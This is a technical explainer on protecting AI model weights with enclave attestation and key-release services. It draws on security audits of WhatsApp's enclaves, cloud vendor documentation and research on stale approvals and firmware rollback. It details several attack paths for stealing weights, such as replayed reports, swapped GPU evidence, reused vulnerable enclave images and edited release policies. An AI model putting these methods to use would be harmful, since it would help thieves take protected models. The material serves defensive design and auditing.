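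For the third request, the administrator runs the genuine image on the same server as the ordinary program. The program asks for the key, receives the nonce 3a77 and passes it to the genuine enclave. The enclave generates a key pair and returns a new, valid report containing pk_B. The program forwards this report but substitutes its own public key, pk_X, so that it can read the answer. The hashes differ, so the service refuses the request.

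The program could also forward pk_B unchanged. Every check would pass, and the service would reply with Enc(pk_B, data key). But the program can't decrypt the reply, because the private key sk_B is in the genuine enclave's memory. It can relay the reply to that enclave, which is entitled to the data key.

The impostor would succeed if the report contained only a nonce, because the report really is new and the service could not verify whose public key it had received. If the report contained only a public key, the replay would pass the checks but would be useless to the administrator without sk_A. The nonce becomes essential once somebody has stolen a private key.

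### One stolen key and every later session

WhatsApp's enclaves had this weakness before launch, which Trail of Bits reported as finding TOB-WAPI-7 and rated high severity. Each enclave presented a certificate containing a signed report. The report included the hash of the enclave's public key but no random number from the phone, so one certificate could serve any number of connections. Anyone who extracted the matching private key once could impersonate the enclave from then on, with no further access to the processor.

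Trail of Bits described how a group of Meta engineers without access to the guarded servers might have used this:

1. They buy an AMD processor of the right kind and boot the genuine enclave image on it.
2. They attack its memory with a malicious add-on memory device until they obtain the private key.
3. They take the key and certificate into Meta's network and install a program between the gateway and the real enclaves.
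4. Phones connect to that program and accept its certificate. It records each request and passes it on to a real enclave.

Users would get normal answers and notice nothing.

The missing nonce made difficult attacks much more worthwhile. Tampering with memory is often unreliable and may draw attention in a working data centre. Some attacks that infer a key from a processor's timing or power use need millions of signatures. In a private laboratory, attackers could keep trying until they succeeded once. Trail of Bits explains that with fresh reports, a stolen session key would normally expose only one session.

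Meta's fix uses a value called client_random as the nonce in the enclave's evidence. The phone was already sending this random value at the start of each connection as part of TLS, the protocol underneath HTTPS. To reuse a stolen key, an attacker would need a newly signed report linking the next phone's client_random to the old public key. A genuine enclave won't produce one, because Meta has it generate a new key pair for each connection. Trail of Bits reviewed the change in spring 2025 and marked the finding as resolved.

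The repair only prevents a single successful attack from giving access indefinitely. An attacker who keeps control of a running enclave can still read the sessions it handles.

Meta uses one random number for both the TLS handshake and attestation. *REIM* (2026), an IETF draft, distinguishes the two uses in its terminology. TLS's random values are used in the handshake and to derive keys, while an attestation nonce shows that evidence is fresh. Sharing the number works for WhatsApp because the phone chooses and checks it. Trail of Bits recommends that other developers attest to a value derived from the handshake transcript, which is the set of messages the two sides exchange to set up the connection. This ties the attestation report to everything they agreed on, including their keys.

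A key service without a nonce would have a similar problem. A thief who obtained one enclave's private key could reuse that enclave's report to get each new model key the owner added to the service.

### Which program is asking

An enclave may contain several programs that shouldn't share secrets. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's version of Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. The product usually treats each machine as one enclave. The processor measures the enclave at startup, before anyone knows which containers it will run. Two containers on the same machine therefore have identical launch evidence. If key release relied on that evidence alone, either container could fetch the other's keys.

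The remedy is to put the container's identity, which must come from a source the owner trusts, into the report's free field next to the nonce. In ordinary Kubernetes, a central control system identifies each container, but Confidential AI treats that system as a possible attacker because whoever runs the cluster controls it. In the company's example of a licensed model, a container gets the encrypted weights but no key if it runs a different image. The same applies to the right image with different start-up arguments, since these could make a harmless program do something harmful.

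The free field is only as reliable as the software that fills it. In the example with the bank's administrator, the impostor failed because the genuine enclave would only obtain reports covering its own public key. If that enclave had obtained reports over any hash a program sent it, the impostor could have requested one over H(3a77 || pk_X) and received the model key. Trail of Bits raised a related concern about Meta's plan to put applications in containers: a compromised application that could generate its own reports, or change the information about itself in them, could hide that nobody had logged its software. A reviewer of an enclave image should therefore find out which programs in it can request a report and what they can put in the free field.

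### Tying the GPU to the processor

The processor's report doesn't cover the GPU, where the weights and prompts end up. In finding TOB-WAPI-28, also of high severity, Trail of Bits reported that WhatsApp's enclaves switched on the GPU's protected mode but never requested evidence from the GPU. A Meta engineer could have built a device that impersonated a protected NVIDIA GPU, logged the data, and used a real GPU in unprotected mode to do the arithmetic. The processor's report would still have been correct, so it wouldn't have exposed the device. Meta fixed this by adding the GPU check that its enclaves now make at boot.

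The verifier also needs to check that the processor and GPU reports come from the same server. Suppose the bank has two servers, one with a protected GPU and one with an unprotected GPU. Its administrator could send the processor report from the second server with the GPU report from the first. Both reports would be genuine, so if the verifier checked them separately, the key would go to the server with the unprotected GPU.

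In NVIDIA's flow for whole virtual machines, the verifier issues one fresh nonce. A program in the enclave then collects the processor's evidence, the GPU's evidence and the guest's measurements, all bound to that nonce, so the verifier can reject a GPU report recorded earlier. According to NVIDIA, the key service also confirms the requester's identity before it releases the model key.

The Kubernetes flow uses more components. Kubernetes chooses a suitable machine, and software called Kata starts the pod in its own measured virtual machine, which avoids the problem of many containers sharing one report. Inside the virtual machine, a program called the Confidential Data Hub requests the model key, and another, the Attestation Agent, gets the nonce and gathers the evidence. NVIDIA includes the workload, its identity and the runtime policy in this evidence, along with the processor, GPU and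 guest.

The Kubernetes flow relies on Trustee, which ties the reports together more tightly than a shared nonce does. The enclave collects the GPU's evidence first and puts its hash into the processor's report. In simplified form, the free field becomes

H( n || pk || H(GPU evidence) )

The processor has signed a statement about one particular GPU report, so nobody can remove that report, replace it or combine it with another machine's on the way to the verifier. With only a shared nonce, an administrator could ask a different GPU to sign the same nonce and then swap the reports in transit. Trustee's key service splits the bundle when it arrives, and the attestation service gives a separate result for each device.

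A fake device inside the server could still forward the enclave's requests to a genuine GPU elsewhere. The encrypted channel between the enclave's GPU driver and the GPU defends against this. If the driver sets up the channel with the same GPU whose evidence it has checked, a device in the middle can pass data along but can't read it. This works only if the driver is trustworthy, which has to be established from the processor's evidence.

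WhatsApp's enclaves check their own GPUs, so the phone never sees a GPU report and relies on the measured software to have done the check. This is simpler for the phone, but the GPU check dates from the last boot, whereas the processor's report is new for each connection.

A common format for all this is still in progress. Slides from the 2026 FOSDEM conference on open-source software list two unfinished documents, one that classifies machines that have several sources of evidence and one that standardises evidence from attached devices such as GPUs.

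### A trial on Google Cloud

The security firm CENSUS tried to build a complete chain of this kind on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports that each vendor's attestation worked. Intel's attestation service also offered a combined check of the processor and GPU, but it did not work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems. The researchers therefore joined the two checks by hand:

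1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the enclave.
2. The program creates a key pair and a certificate, and puts the nonce and the certificate's hash into the processor's report.
3. The client checks the report, including its measurements, nonce and certificate hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
5. Over that connection, the program has the GPU attested and returns a signed token. The client checks the token using NVIDIA's service and its own policy.
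6. If everything passes, the client uploads its workload.

The certificate lets the client verify that the GPU token came from the virtual machine whose processor report it has just checked.

However, the server program chose the nonce for the GPU. The client couldn't compare it with a number of its own, so it had to trust the program to request a new GPU report and not return an old one. This is acceptable if the client has approved the program's measurement, but it adds to what that program must do correctly. The MITRE draft by Spina and colleagues avoids the problem by letting the verifier recompute the GPU's nonce.

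CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware, including firmware the driver loads into it, but not the driver itself. Because the driver sets up the GPU's encryption, a malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted channel while the GPU's evidence looked normal. The owner therefore has to approve the processor's measurements as well as the GPU's, and the processor's measurements must cover the driver, either directly or through a mechanism such as dm-verity that depends on them.

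The researchers also couldn't rely on the newest driver, because version 565, which was newer than the version in the deployment guide, crashed the guest's kernel. After each reboot, the GPU had to enter a "ready" state before it would run anything. The attestation report didn't include that state, so the server program had to check it separately.

Relying on a vendor's verdict also caused trouble. CENSUS advises clients of Intel's attestation service to verify the signature on its token and compare the token's contents with the original report, because otherwise they are trusting Intel's online service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found a bug during its tests and reported it to Intel. This comparison can catch an error in the service, but not misconduct by Intel. CENSUS notes that Intel could re-sign an altered report with a valid certificate chain, though it considers this unlikely.

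The study used a preview of Google's machines in early 2025, so some of the faults may be gone. Any system that combines evidence from two vendors needs to check which nonce, certificate and driver each report covers.

### The moment of release

Suppose the key service issues its nonce at 10:00:00 and receives a valid report at 10:00:02. The report shows that a genuine processor signed it within those two seconds, that the enclave had started with approved software and the required settings, and that only the holder of sk can read the reply. If the system attests the GPU for each request, the evidence also shows that the GPU passed its checks. It doesn't show whether an attacker has broken into the enclave since it started, because exploiting a bug in running software need not change any measurement.

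The service can't take back a data key it has sent. The owner can refuse every later request and replace or delete the wrapping key, but the enclave still has the data key in its memory. Encrypting the weights again with a new data key protects only the new copies. Somebody at the bank who has kept the old encrypted file and later obtains the old data key can still open that file.

CENSUS compares key release by an outside service with a scheme in which the virtual machine generates its own disk key and a virtual security chip seals it, so that only the same machine in the same measured state can recover it. With the sealed key, the machine can restart without a network connection, but nobody outside can withdraw the key. With an outside service, the owner can refuse to release the key at the next start, but a service outage may also keep an approved machine from starting. The owner's control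 depends on how often the enclave has to request the key again. The owner has to rely on the enclave's own software to erase a key already in use, and should check that the software does so before approving its measurement.

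## Who controls the key service and its release rules

In the earlier example, the bank's administrator failed to get the model key because the key service applied its release policy correctly. Someone who can change that policy can add the hash of their own program, or remove the attestation condition, and then request the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that anyone allowed to edit a key service's decryption policy can technically decrypt the weights.

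### When editing the policy amounts to having the key

The claim depends on four premises:

1. The key service grants any request that satisfies the current policy.
2. The editor can write a policy that their own program satisfies.
3. The editor can get hold of the encrypted weights.
4. Nobody else has to agree before the new policy takes effect.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who takes over a model owner's AWS administrator account. The thief finds the encrypted weights in the owner's storage, looks up which key protects them, and edits that key's policy, then decrypts the weights without having to attack an enclave.

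AWS tries to separate the people who manage a key from those who may decrypt with it, but the separation is weak. AWS's *Default key policy* warns that key administrators can give themselves permissions they lack, because they can change the policy. People who manage a key's tags and aliases (its labels and alternative names) can also affect who has access. An owner who wants to know who can decrypt the weights has to count all these people.

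Getting the encrypted weights is often easy, since they are encrypted so that they can be kept in less secure storage. In the opening example, the bank's administrator has the encrypted file but can't edit the policy. An administrator at the model owner can edit the policy and can probably get a copy of the file, so the claim applies mainly to the owner's staff and to anyone who steals their accounts.

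The claim fails if a change needs several parties' approval, as with the two signatures on a Weight Custody Manifest, or if nobody can change the policy at all. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault lets an owner mark a release policy as immutable when creating a key. After that, according to Microsoft's *Create Key*, nobody can change it "under any circumstances". The owner has to request this, because release policies are mutable by default, according to Microsoft's *az keyvault key*.

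If an approved image turns out to have a flaw, the owner can't remove it from an immutable policy and would have to disable the whole key and wrap the data keys again under a new one. The flag also freezes only the release policy. If that policy accepts any token from the owner's attestation service and relies on that service to check the measurement, an administrator could loosen the attestation service's policy instead. To prevent this, the immutable policy should itself name the approved measurement.

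AWS policies can't be made final in the same way. If an owner gives only one user access to a key and then deletes that user, nobody on the owner's side can manage the key, but AWS Support can restore access. This helps after an accident, but it also means that somebody at AWS can bypass a policy that leaves no customer in control.

### Three places to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three placements, each of which puts the power to edit in different hands.

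| Placement | Who the owner must trust | What the owner must build | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The provider, and everyone who can administer the owner's account | Little more than the policy | A thief with an administrator's account edits the policy |
| A service on the owner's own machine | The owner's administrators | Key storage, checks on evidence, and a secure connection to the enclave | The service accepts bad evidence, or someone breaks into it |
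| A service inside the enclave | The chip maker, and whoever approves the enclave's image | Key storage and checks on evidence, plus a way to keep keys through a restart | A flaw in the enclave exposes the keys, or a restart destroys them |

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient because it may already be able to check the provider's enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic object that the provider has physical and network access to the service and could bypass its policies. This matters most when the provider also hosts the enclave and stores the encrypted weights.

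Microsoft's Managed HSM service keeps keys in a certified hardware security module, a device built to use keys without revealing them. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes how a customer can get cryptographic proof that a key has never left the module, and recommends this to customers who want protection even from cloud providers. However, the module can export a key that has a release policy, which Microsoft describes as the only exception to its rule against exporting keys. The proof is therefore less useful for a model key that the service releases to enclaves, since the policy still determines who gets a copy.

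Running the key service on the owner's own machine protects the release policy from a thief who has only the owner's cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it eliminates the risk of a thief editing the policy, but that seems too strong, because the owner's service has administrators too. In Trustee, the open-source key service described earlier, anyone with an administrator's private key can replace the release policy with one command, and one of the built-in choices is to allow every request. That key now needs the protection that the cloud account needed before.

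A key service inside the enclave can generate the key there, and the key never has to leave. The main difficulty is storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that some enclaves have no persistent storage and no reproducible source of secret random numbers, so they cannot easily recover a key after a restart. An enclave that never shuts down could hold its keys in encrypted memory, but a power cut would destroy them unless another enclave had a copy. If the release policy is part of the measured image, nobody can edit it without changing the measurement, so whoever approves images controls changes to the policy.

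### RAND's security levels 4 and 5

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five security levels for protecting weights. The top two are for models with dangerous capabilities and are meant to withstand thieves ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND strongly recommends enclaves for levels 4 and 5, where they are available, and sets three requirements:

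- The enclave has protections against physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the enclave and stays there.
- The code in the enclave is prespecified, audited and signed, and the audit confirms that it uses the weights only as the AI workload needs and doesn't leak them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the requirement about keys as effectively ruling out the first two placements. The requirement would also rule out the arrangement with the bank, in which the model owner creates the data key on an ordinary machine and sends it to the enclave. To comply, the owner would probably have to encrypt the weights in its own enclave, which would check the evidence from the bank's enclave and then send the key there directly, so that no administrator would see it.

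An owner who accepts any code with the builder's signature ensures that the code is signed but hardly prespecifies it. A list of exact hashes better fits the wording of the code requirement.

For level 5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights. At either level, the owner may want to keep the weights out of its own reach from the start of training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the owner can do this by training inside an enclave, or by training on hardened servers and destroying the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready.

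### How release policies look in practice

AWS has one of the simplest formats. An example in AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* comes down to this:

allow decryption if role = data-processing and image hash = 9fedcba8…

The role is an identity in the owner's AWS account, and the hash comes from a signed report from a Nitro Enclave, AWS's type of enclave. The service rejects any request without a valid report containing that hash. A policy can also name other registers, such as the one for the enclave's kernel. AWS has similar conditions for whole virtual machines that use NitroTPM, its virtual security chip.

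An AWS policy is a list of permissions, and a request needs to satisfy only one of them. If the owner adds the permission above, which requires attestation, but leaves a general permission to decrypt, the host can use the general one and skip attestation. This is an easy mistake because the default policy lets the whole account perform every action on the key, subject to the account's other settings. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for errors, rates this mistake as high severity. Its check *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced* requires an attestation condition on every permission to decrypt with an enclave's key.

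On Azure, Microsoft's attestation service checks the evidence and issues a signed token, and Key Vault compares the token with the key's release policy. The policy names the trusted attestation service and the required claims. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* includes "greater" and "less" as well as "equals", so an owner can set a minimum version.

The example release policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires an AMD virtual machine that complies with Azure's standards, but it doesn't specify which program the machine must run. Key Vault separately checks that the requester has permission to ask for the key. An owner who copied this example to protect model weights would be relying on that permission to keep other software from getting the key.

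Confidential Space, Google's service for running containers in enclaves, uses a token in a similar way. The program presents Google's token, and if its claims match the data owner's condition, the program receives temporary access to an account that can read the protected data. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, a condition on the container's hash lets several parties agree on one authorised program. The condition can also name where the container is stored, and the example location ends in "latest". A policy with only this location condition would accept any container the publisher later put there.

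In its audit of Confidential Space, NCC Group (2025) warned about policies that let a program in Google's cloud use resources at AWS. If such a policy doesn't check that the token contains the word "STABLE", a debug image could gain access. Omitting that one line can make the rest of the policy ineffective. Google documents this claim, but the auditors thought some readers might miss its importance.

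In Trustee, the resource policy determines which secrets an attested enclave may receive. Confidential Containers' *Policies*, from the open-source project behind Trustee, says the default resource policy accepts evidence from any genuine enclave, whatever software it runs. Under that default, the bank's administrator could start a malicious image in a genuine enclave and receive the model key. The owner should require the "affirming" grade, which the attestation service gives only when the evidence matches the reference values. The resource policy can also set different rules for different secrets, such as releasing one only to AMD machines and another only to Intel machines.

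Red Hat's version of Trustee stores its policies as config maps, which are ordinary settings files in a Kubernetes cluster (Red Hat, *Chapter 3. Configure*). Anyone with permission to edit those files can presumably change the policies. The model owner should therefore run Trustee in its own cluster, not the bank's.

### Who runs the verifier

| System | Who runs the verifier | What the customer can inspect |
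|---|---|---|
| AWS | AWS | The measurements in each request, through AWS's logs, but not the checking code |
| Azure | Microsoft, inside an enclave | The signed token, the verifier's own evidence, and who signed its code |
| Confidential Space | Google, or Intel as an alternative | The signed token and its claims |
| Trustee | Whoever installs it | Everything, if the owner runs it |

To let customers check its verifier, Microsoft moved the critical steps, such as evaluating policies and signing tokens, into an Intel SGX enclave. The certificate for the token's signature contains that enclave's evidence, so a customer can confirm that the signing key belongs to a real enclave. The customer can also compare the identity of whoever signed the enclave's code with Microsoft's official value, but has to ask Microsoft's support staff for that value. A match shows that Microsoft signed the code,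 but not what the code does.

In Google's service, Google Cloud chooses the reference values and the verifier's rules, while the customer decides which of the resulting claims to require. Customers can check the token's signature themselves, even offline. For Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines, they can also skip the service and get the hardware's report directly with open-source tools. NCC Group's *Public Report* on Confidential Space describes how the service integrates with Intel's verifier, which Google doesn't run.

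The argument for letting a provider run the verifier is that evidence is hard to check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an owner who builds a key service may make security mistakes when checking it. Auditors found gaps in WhatsApp's checks, which suggests that even large companies make such mistakes. A provider keeps the verifier running, collects the chip makers' certificates and fixes bugs for every customer at once. *Key Release*, part of an online guide to confidential computing, considers relying on a provider fine for many teams and notes that AWS has a strong incentive to protect its attestation system.

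The argument against relying on AWS is that the customer can't audit how it verifies reports or applies policies. *Key Release* judges a provider-run verifier insufficient for an owner who worries that the provider might act against them. The provider could approve a false report, and the owner would see an ordinary successful request in the log.

*Key Release* ranks key services from K0, which ignores attestation, to K4. It places AWS at K2, and K3 is for services that check exact measurements independently but don't confirm which session is asking. This ranking mixes who does the checking with what they check. AWS encrypts its reply to the public key in the enclave's report, so an impostor who forwards somebody else's report can't read it. A K3 service might send the key to that impostor, so an owner who trusts AWS would be safer at K2 than at K3.

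Running a separate verifier also helps less on AWS's Nitro Enclaves than on AMD or Intel machines. AWS's own system produces and signs the evidence for Nitro Enclaves, so an independent verifier still relies on AWS to report honestly. On AMD or Intel machines, the chip maker signs the evidence, so an owner who checks it directly doesn't need to rely on the cloud provider's verdict.

For servers in a bank's basement, the model owner in the opening example will probably need Trustee or a similar service, or a specialist firm that runs one. AWS's conditions recognise only reports from AWS's machines. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* confirms that Azure's Key Vault accepts only tokens from Microsoft's attestation service.

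### Controls on administrators

Whichever service the owner picks, a useful first control is to require more than a login from administrators who change its policy. Microsoft's attestation service, for example, has an "isolated" mode in which the customer must sign every policy update. A thief who steals an administrator's password then can't change the verifier's policy, as long as the owner keeps the signing key where that password can't unlock it.

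Logs can reveal the theft of a key, though they can't prevent it. NVIDIA's reference design requires the key service to report a key identifier, a request identifier and the policy version whether it releases or refuses a key. Suppose an administrator replaces version 41 of the policy with one that accepts every request, takes the model key, and restores the old text as version 43. Anyone who read the policy afterwards would find nothing wrong. A log entry showing a release under version 42 would reveal the theft, provided that the administrator can't edit the log. NVIDIA also forbids prompts, responses, keys and model data in these records, so that an investigator can read them without gaining access to the secrets.

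For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. If enclaves start once a week and the service is online for 15 minutes each time, a thief can reach it for

15 / (7 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.15% of the week

If the key service is kept offline, a server that crashes at night may have to wait for someone to connect the service. An insider who has already changed the policy can wait for the next connection, so somebody should review the policy before the service goes online.

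The owner can also split the key so that no single service holds it. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *EigenAI*. An operator runs the model and publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer. If somebody disputes an answer, several verifiers run the request again in enclaves and compare the results. To read the record, they need a private key, which the system divides into n shares held by separate key services. Any t of these shares can rebuild the key.

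Shamir's secret sharing, the method that Alves and colleagues give as an example, is simple when t is 2. Take the secret as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and give each service one point on the line. If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is

f(x) = 7 + 3x

and three services receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. The first service can't work out the secret, because lines through its point cross the axis at every height. The first and third together can calculate the slope, (16 − 10) / (3 − 1) = 3, and then the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. For a larger t, the line becomes a curve that takes t points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing at all.

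In EigenAI, each key service independently checks the enclave's evidence, including whether it is recent and whether the image is approved. It then sends its share of the private key over an encrypted connection. The enclave rebuilds the key in memory, decrypts the record, and erases the key. The system also replaces the key periodically, and the services will not rebuild retired keys.

Splitting the key defeats the claim about policy editors as long as different people control the services, because someone who can edit the policy at one service gets only one share, which is useless alone. But every enclave that passes the checks rebuilds the whole key, so a thief who breaks into one such enclave can read every record encrypted under that key. The split also protects only the published record. Alves and colleagues list the operator as having no access to plain text, but the operator runs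 the model and encrypts the result, so this seems possible only if it does both inside an enclave.

A model owner could split a weights key the same way, with one share at its own service, one at a custodian's and one at an auditor's. Each would need to keep its own list of approved measurements. If the custodian and auditor copied the model owner's list, one bad entry would release every share.

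## What happens when approvals go out of date

Suppose the model owner approves an enclave image in March, and in June a researcher publishes a way to break into it. The image still has the same hash, so the bank's server passes every check and the key service keeps releasing the model key. The approval was reasonable in March, but somebody now has to withdraw it.

Approvals can be out of date in four places, and each needs a different repair.

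| What is out of date | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The list of approved measurements | It still contains an image with a known flaw | Remove the hash |
| A minimum version | It is still 23, although version 24 closes a hole | Raise the minimum |
| A revocation list | The host presents yesterday's copy, which doesn't mention the bad image | Make old copies expire |
| A key in use | An enclave still has the model key after the owner withdrew its image | Have the enclave erase the key, or restart it |

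The owner can remove a hash or raise a minimum on its own computers. Old revocation lists and keys in use are harder to deal with, because they are on machines someone else may control.

### Retired images that still get the key

When an owner retires an enclave image, it also has to end that image's access to the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are most worried about images that an owner retires because of a security flaw. They call the resulting attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The bank's administrator could carry it out like this:

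1. The bank moves to a repaired image in July, and the administrator keeps a copy of the March image.
2. The administrator starts the March image on the bank's server.
3. The processor correctly reports the March hash. The hash is still on the owner's list, so the key service sends the model key.
4. The administrator uses the published flaw to run their own code inside the enclave, and copies out the key.

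The administrator would have to find an unfixed flaw to attack the July image, which could take a skilled team months, but the flaw in the March image is already publicly described and may have a working exploit. An old hash left on the approved list is therefore as useful to the administrator as a new flaw, and probably takes less work to use. Because the administrator also chooses which approved image to start, the list is only as secure as its least secure image.

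Suppose the owner releases an image every week and never removes one, and each image has a 2% chance of turning out to have a serious flaw, independently of the others. After a year, the chance that the list contains at least one such image is

1 − 0.98⁵² ≈ 0.65, or 65%

If the owner kept only the two newest images, it would be about 4%. Real flaws often affect many releases in a row, so the 65% is only a rough guide, but the risk does rise as the list grows. Owners will be tempted to let it grow, since removing a hash might stop a server that somebody forgot to update, while leaving the hash on the list causes no visible trouble. An owner who approves a signing key instead of hashes has no list to shorten, and needs to set a minimum release number or keep a list of forbidden images.

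### Patch levels and rollback

A flaw in the processor's firmware affects every image that runs on it, so the verifier's owner can't fix it by changing the list of images. AMD and Intel both raise a security version number when they fix such a flaw, but the owner has different work to do for each.

On AMD hardware, the server operator installs the new firmware, and the owner has to find out about the fix and raise the minimum firmware version. Until then, a machine with the old firmware still passes attestation.

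AMD also lets an operator run new firmware provisionally and go back if it causes problems. This is useful for testing, but a dishonest operator could exploit it if verifiers counted the provisional version. Suppose the minimum is 23 and the bank's server has committed to version 22, which has a known hole:

1. The administrator installs version 23 provisionally.
2. The enclave requests the model key, and its evidence shows version 23. The key service releases the key.
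3. The administrator rolls the firmware back to version 22.
4. The model key is now in the memory of an enclave that depends on firmware with a known hole.

This is why Contrast counts only committed versions, as Edgeless Systems documents. Both the current committed version and the one committed when the enclave started matter, because someone could have tampered with an enclave that started on flawed firmware, and a later update wouldn't undo the tampering.

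Intel's microcode has a similar safeguard. In the forum post *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, the Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel explains that the processor compares the security version of new microcode with the current one and does not load microcode with a lower version.

Intel calls the process of recovering from a flaw "trusted computing base recovery". The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software on which an enclave's security depends. Intel numbers these recoveries, and publishes signed data for each one that tells verifiers which versions are out of date. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives February 10, 2026 as the date of recovery 21, which fixed flaws in the TDX module. The operator's work depends on which component needs the fix:

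| What the fix changes | What the operator does before attestation shows the fix |
|---|---|
| TDX module | Loads the new module while the machine runs, if the host software supports this; otherwise restarts the machine first |
| Microcode that SGX can update at runtime | Loads it, shuts down every SGX enclave, updates the security version, and starts the enclaves again |
| Microcode that must load from the BIOS, the machine's start-up firmware | Installs a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer |
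| Start-up code that Intel signs, called an authenticated code module | Installs a new BIOS and does a cold reset |

The operator may have to wait for the server's manufacturer to release a BIOS update, so some machines will stay out of date even if the operator is careful.

### Firmware that reported its own version

Before launch, WhatsApp's app compared its minimum patch level with the number in the signed report rather than the one in AMD's certificate. Trail of Bits reported this as finding TOB-WAPI-8.

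Suppose the app requires version 23, and an attacker has compromised the firmware of a machine with version 21:

| | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the app | 23 | Meta |
| Version in the report | 23 | The compromised firmware |
| Version in the certificate | 21 | AMD |

The original check compared 23 with 23 and passed. The phone would then have sent private messages to a machine with a known vulnerability. Trail of Bits notes that researchers had already published ways to extract encryption keys from older versions of this firmware, which an attacker could have used as a starting point.

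Since Meta's repair, the app would find 21 in the certificate and close the connection.

The minimums are in the app's source code, so Meta has to release a new version of the app to raise them. A phone without the update keeps the old minimum. The orchestrator may have a higher one, but it applies that only to the other enclaves. The phone still checks the orchestrator against the old minimum.

### From six weeks to a year of grace

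A verifier can check the correct measurement and still accept an outdated machine if its rules allow one. *SGX.Fail*, a 2022 study by Stephan van Schaik and colleagues, describes this problem in Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX enclaves to keep transactions private. Every machine on the network shared a master key. The network still accepted machines with processor flaws that Intel had disclosed in August 2022. An attacker could have joined with one of these machines, extracted the master key, and decrypted every private transaction since the network began.

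Services accept outdated machines because refusing them all on the day a flaw is disclosed would stop many run by honest operators. A grace period gives operators time to install the fix. But the flaw is public throughout that period, and a thief who operates a server can leave it unpatched.

Intel's grace period has become much longer. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, describes the change from the viewpoint of Fortanix, a company that sells attestation services:

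| Recovery | How long the older data stayed valid after disclosure |
|---|---|
| Before 2024 | At most 6 weeks |
| March 2024 | Up to 6 months |
| November 2024 | 12 months |

Intel now lets verifiers choose between "early" data, which includes the newest requirements at public disclosure, and "standard" data, which adds them 12 months later. The default is "standard". According to Intel's timetable, a verifier on the default setting won't require the February 2026 fixes to the TDX module until February 10, 2027.

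A verifier can also ask for the data for a specific recovery by number. In March 2026, for example, "early" returned the data for recovery 21 and "standard" returned the data for recovery 18. An operator who had installed the fixes up to recovery 20 could ask for the data for recovery 20.

Beekman's main complaint was that a verifier couldn't tell old data from new. Several versions were valid at once, all with signatures leading back to Intel's root key. A host could give the verifier the most lenient version, and the verifier would report that the machine was up to date. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of the recovery numbers. A verifier can now compare the number in its data with the newest one on the list and reject data that is too old. Verifiers that don't make this check are still exposed, so customers of an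 attestation service should ask whether its verifier does.

The one-year grace period is easier to justify for a large cloud, which has to test a new BIOS on thousands of machines, than for a model owner with a few customers. An owner protecting valuable weights should ask for "early" data and set a shorter grace period of its own. Intel describes how to do this in Trust Authority, its verification service. The owner's policy checks the machine's status, then the date of its patch level, then which security advisories apply to it.

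The patch-level date is easy to misread because it refers to the patches a machine has, not the fix it lacks. A server that had installed everything from the August 12, 2025 recovery had a patch level 182 days old when recovery 21 came out on February 10, 2026. A rule that accepts outdated machines for 30 days after their patch-level date would have refused it immediately. To allow 30 days for installing the new fix, the owner has to count from the date of that fix.

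Requiring the newest data has its own risk, because the data can be wrong. Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* explains that in May 2025, Intel's data for recovery 19 required some machines to have a BIOS update when a runtime update should have been enough. Only verifiers that asked for "early" data, or for recovery 19 by number, were affected. A strict owner could have locked out properly repaired servers.

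Every Intel server will eventually fail attestation permanently. Intel stops looking for flaws in a processor at its end-of-servicing date. From the next TCB recovery onwards, Intel's data gives that processor no positive result, however well the operator has maintained it. A bank should find out the end-of-servicing date before it buys servers for a long contract.

### Meta's expiry dates

In early 2025 both of Meta's auditors found that phones would accept an old enclave image indefinitely. Meta now gives each kind of software an expiry period, which starts at the time in Cloudflare's signature. The length of the period depends on how often Meta releases that kind of software. Base images come out weekly and expire after some weeks, while models come out irregularly and expire after some months.

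Expiry works even if nobody notices a flaw. If Meta forgets about an old base image, phones will still start refusing it within weeks. But weeks are too long once somebody has published an attack, so Meta also has a revocation list, which covers every kind of software. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. The enclave includes the list in its evidence, and the phone refuses the connection if the list has expired or names anything the enclave is running.

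Because the enclave gets its list from the host, a dishonest host can withhold a new list and keep supplying an old one until the old one's signature expires, though it can't forge a list. Suppose Meta publishes a list at 9:00 and decides at 10:00 to withdraw an image, which the 12:00 list names. If the host withholds the 12:00 list, phones still accept the 9:00 list until 9:00 the next morning, so the image stays usable for 23 hours after Meta's decision.

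In general, the exposure is

exposure = 24 h − a + c + L

Here a is how old the last list without the image is when Meta makes its decision, c is how far the phone's clock is behind, and L is how long a session continues after the phone's check.

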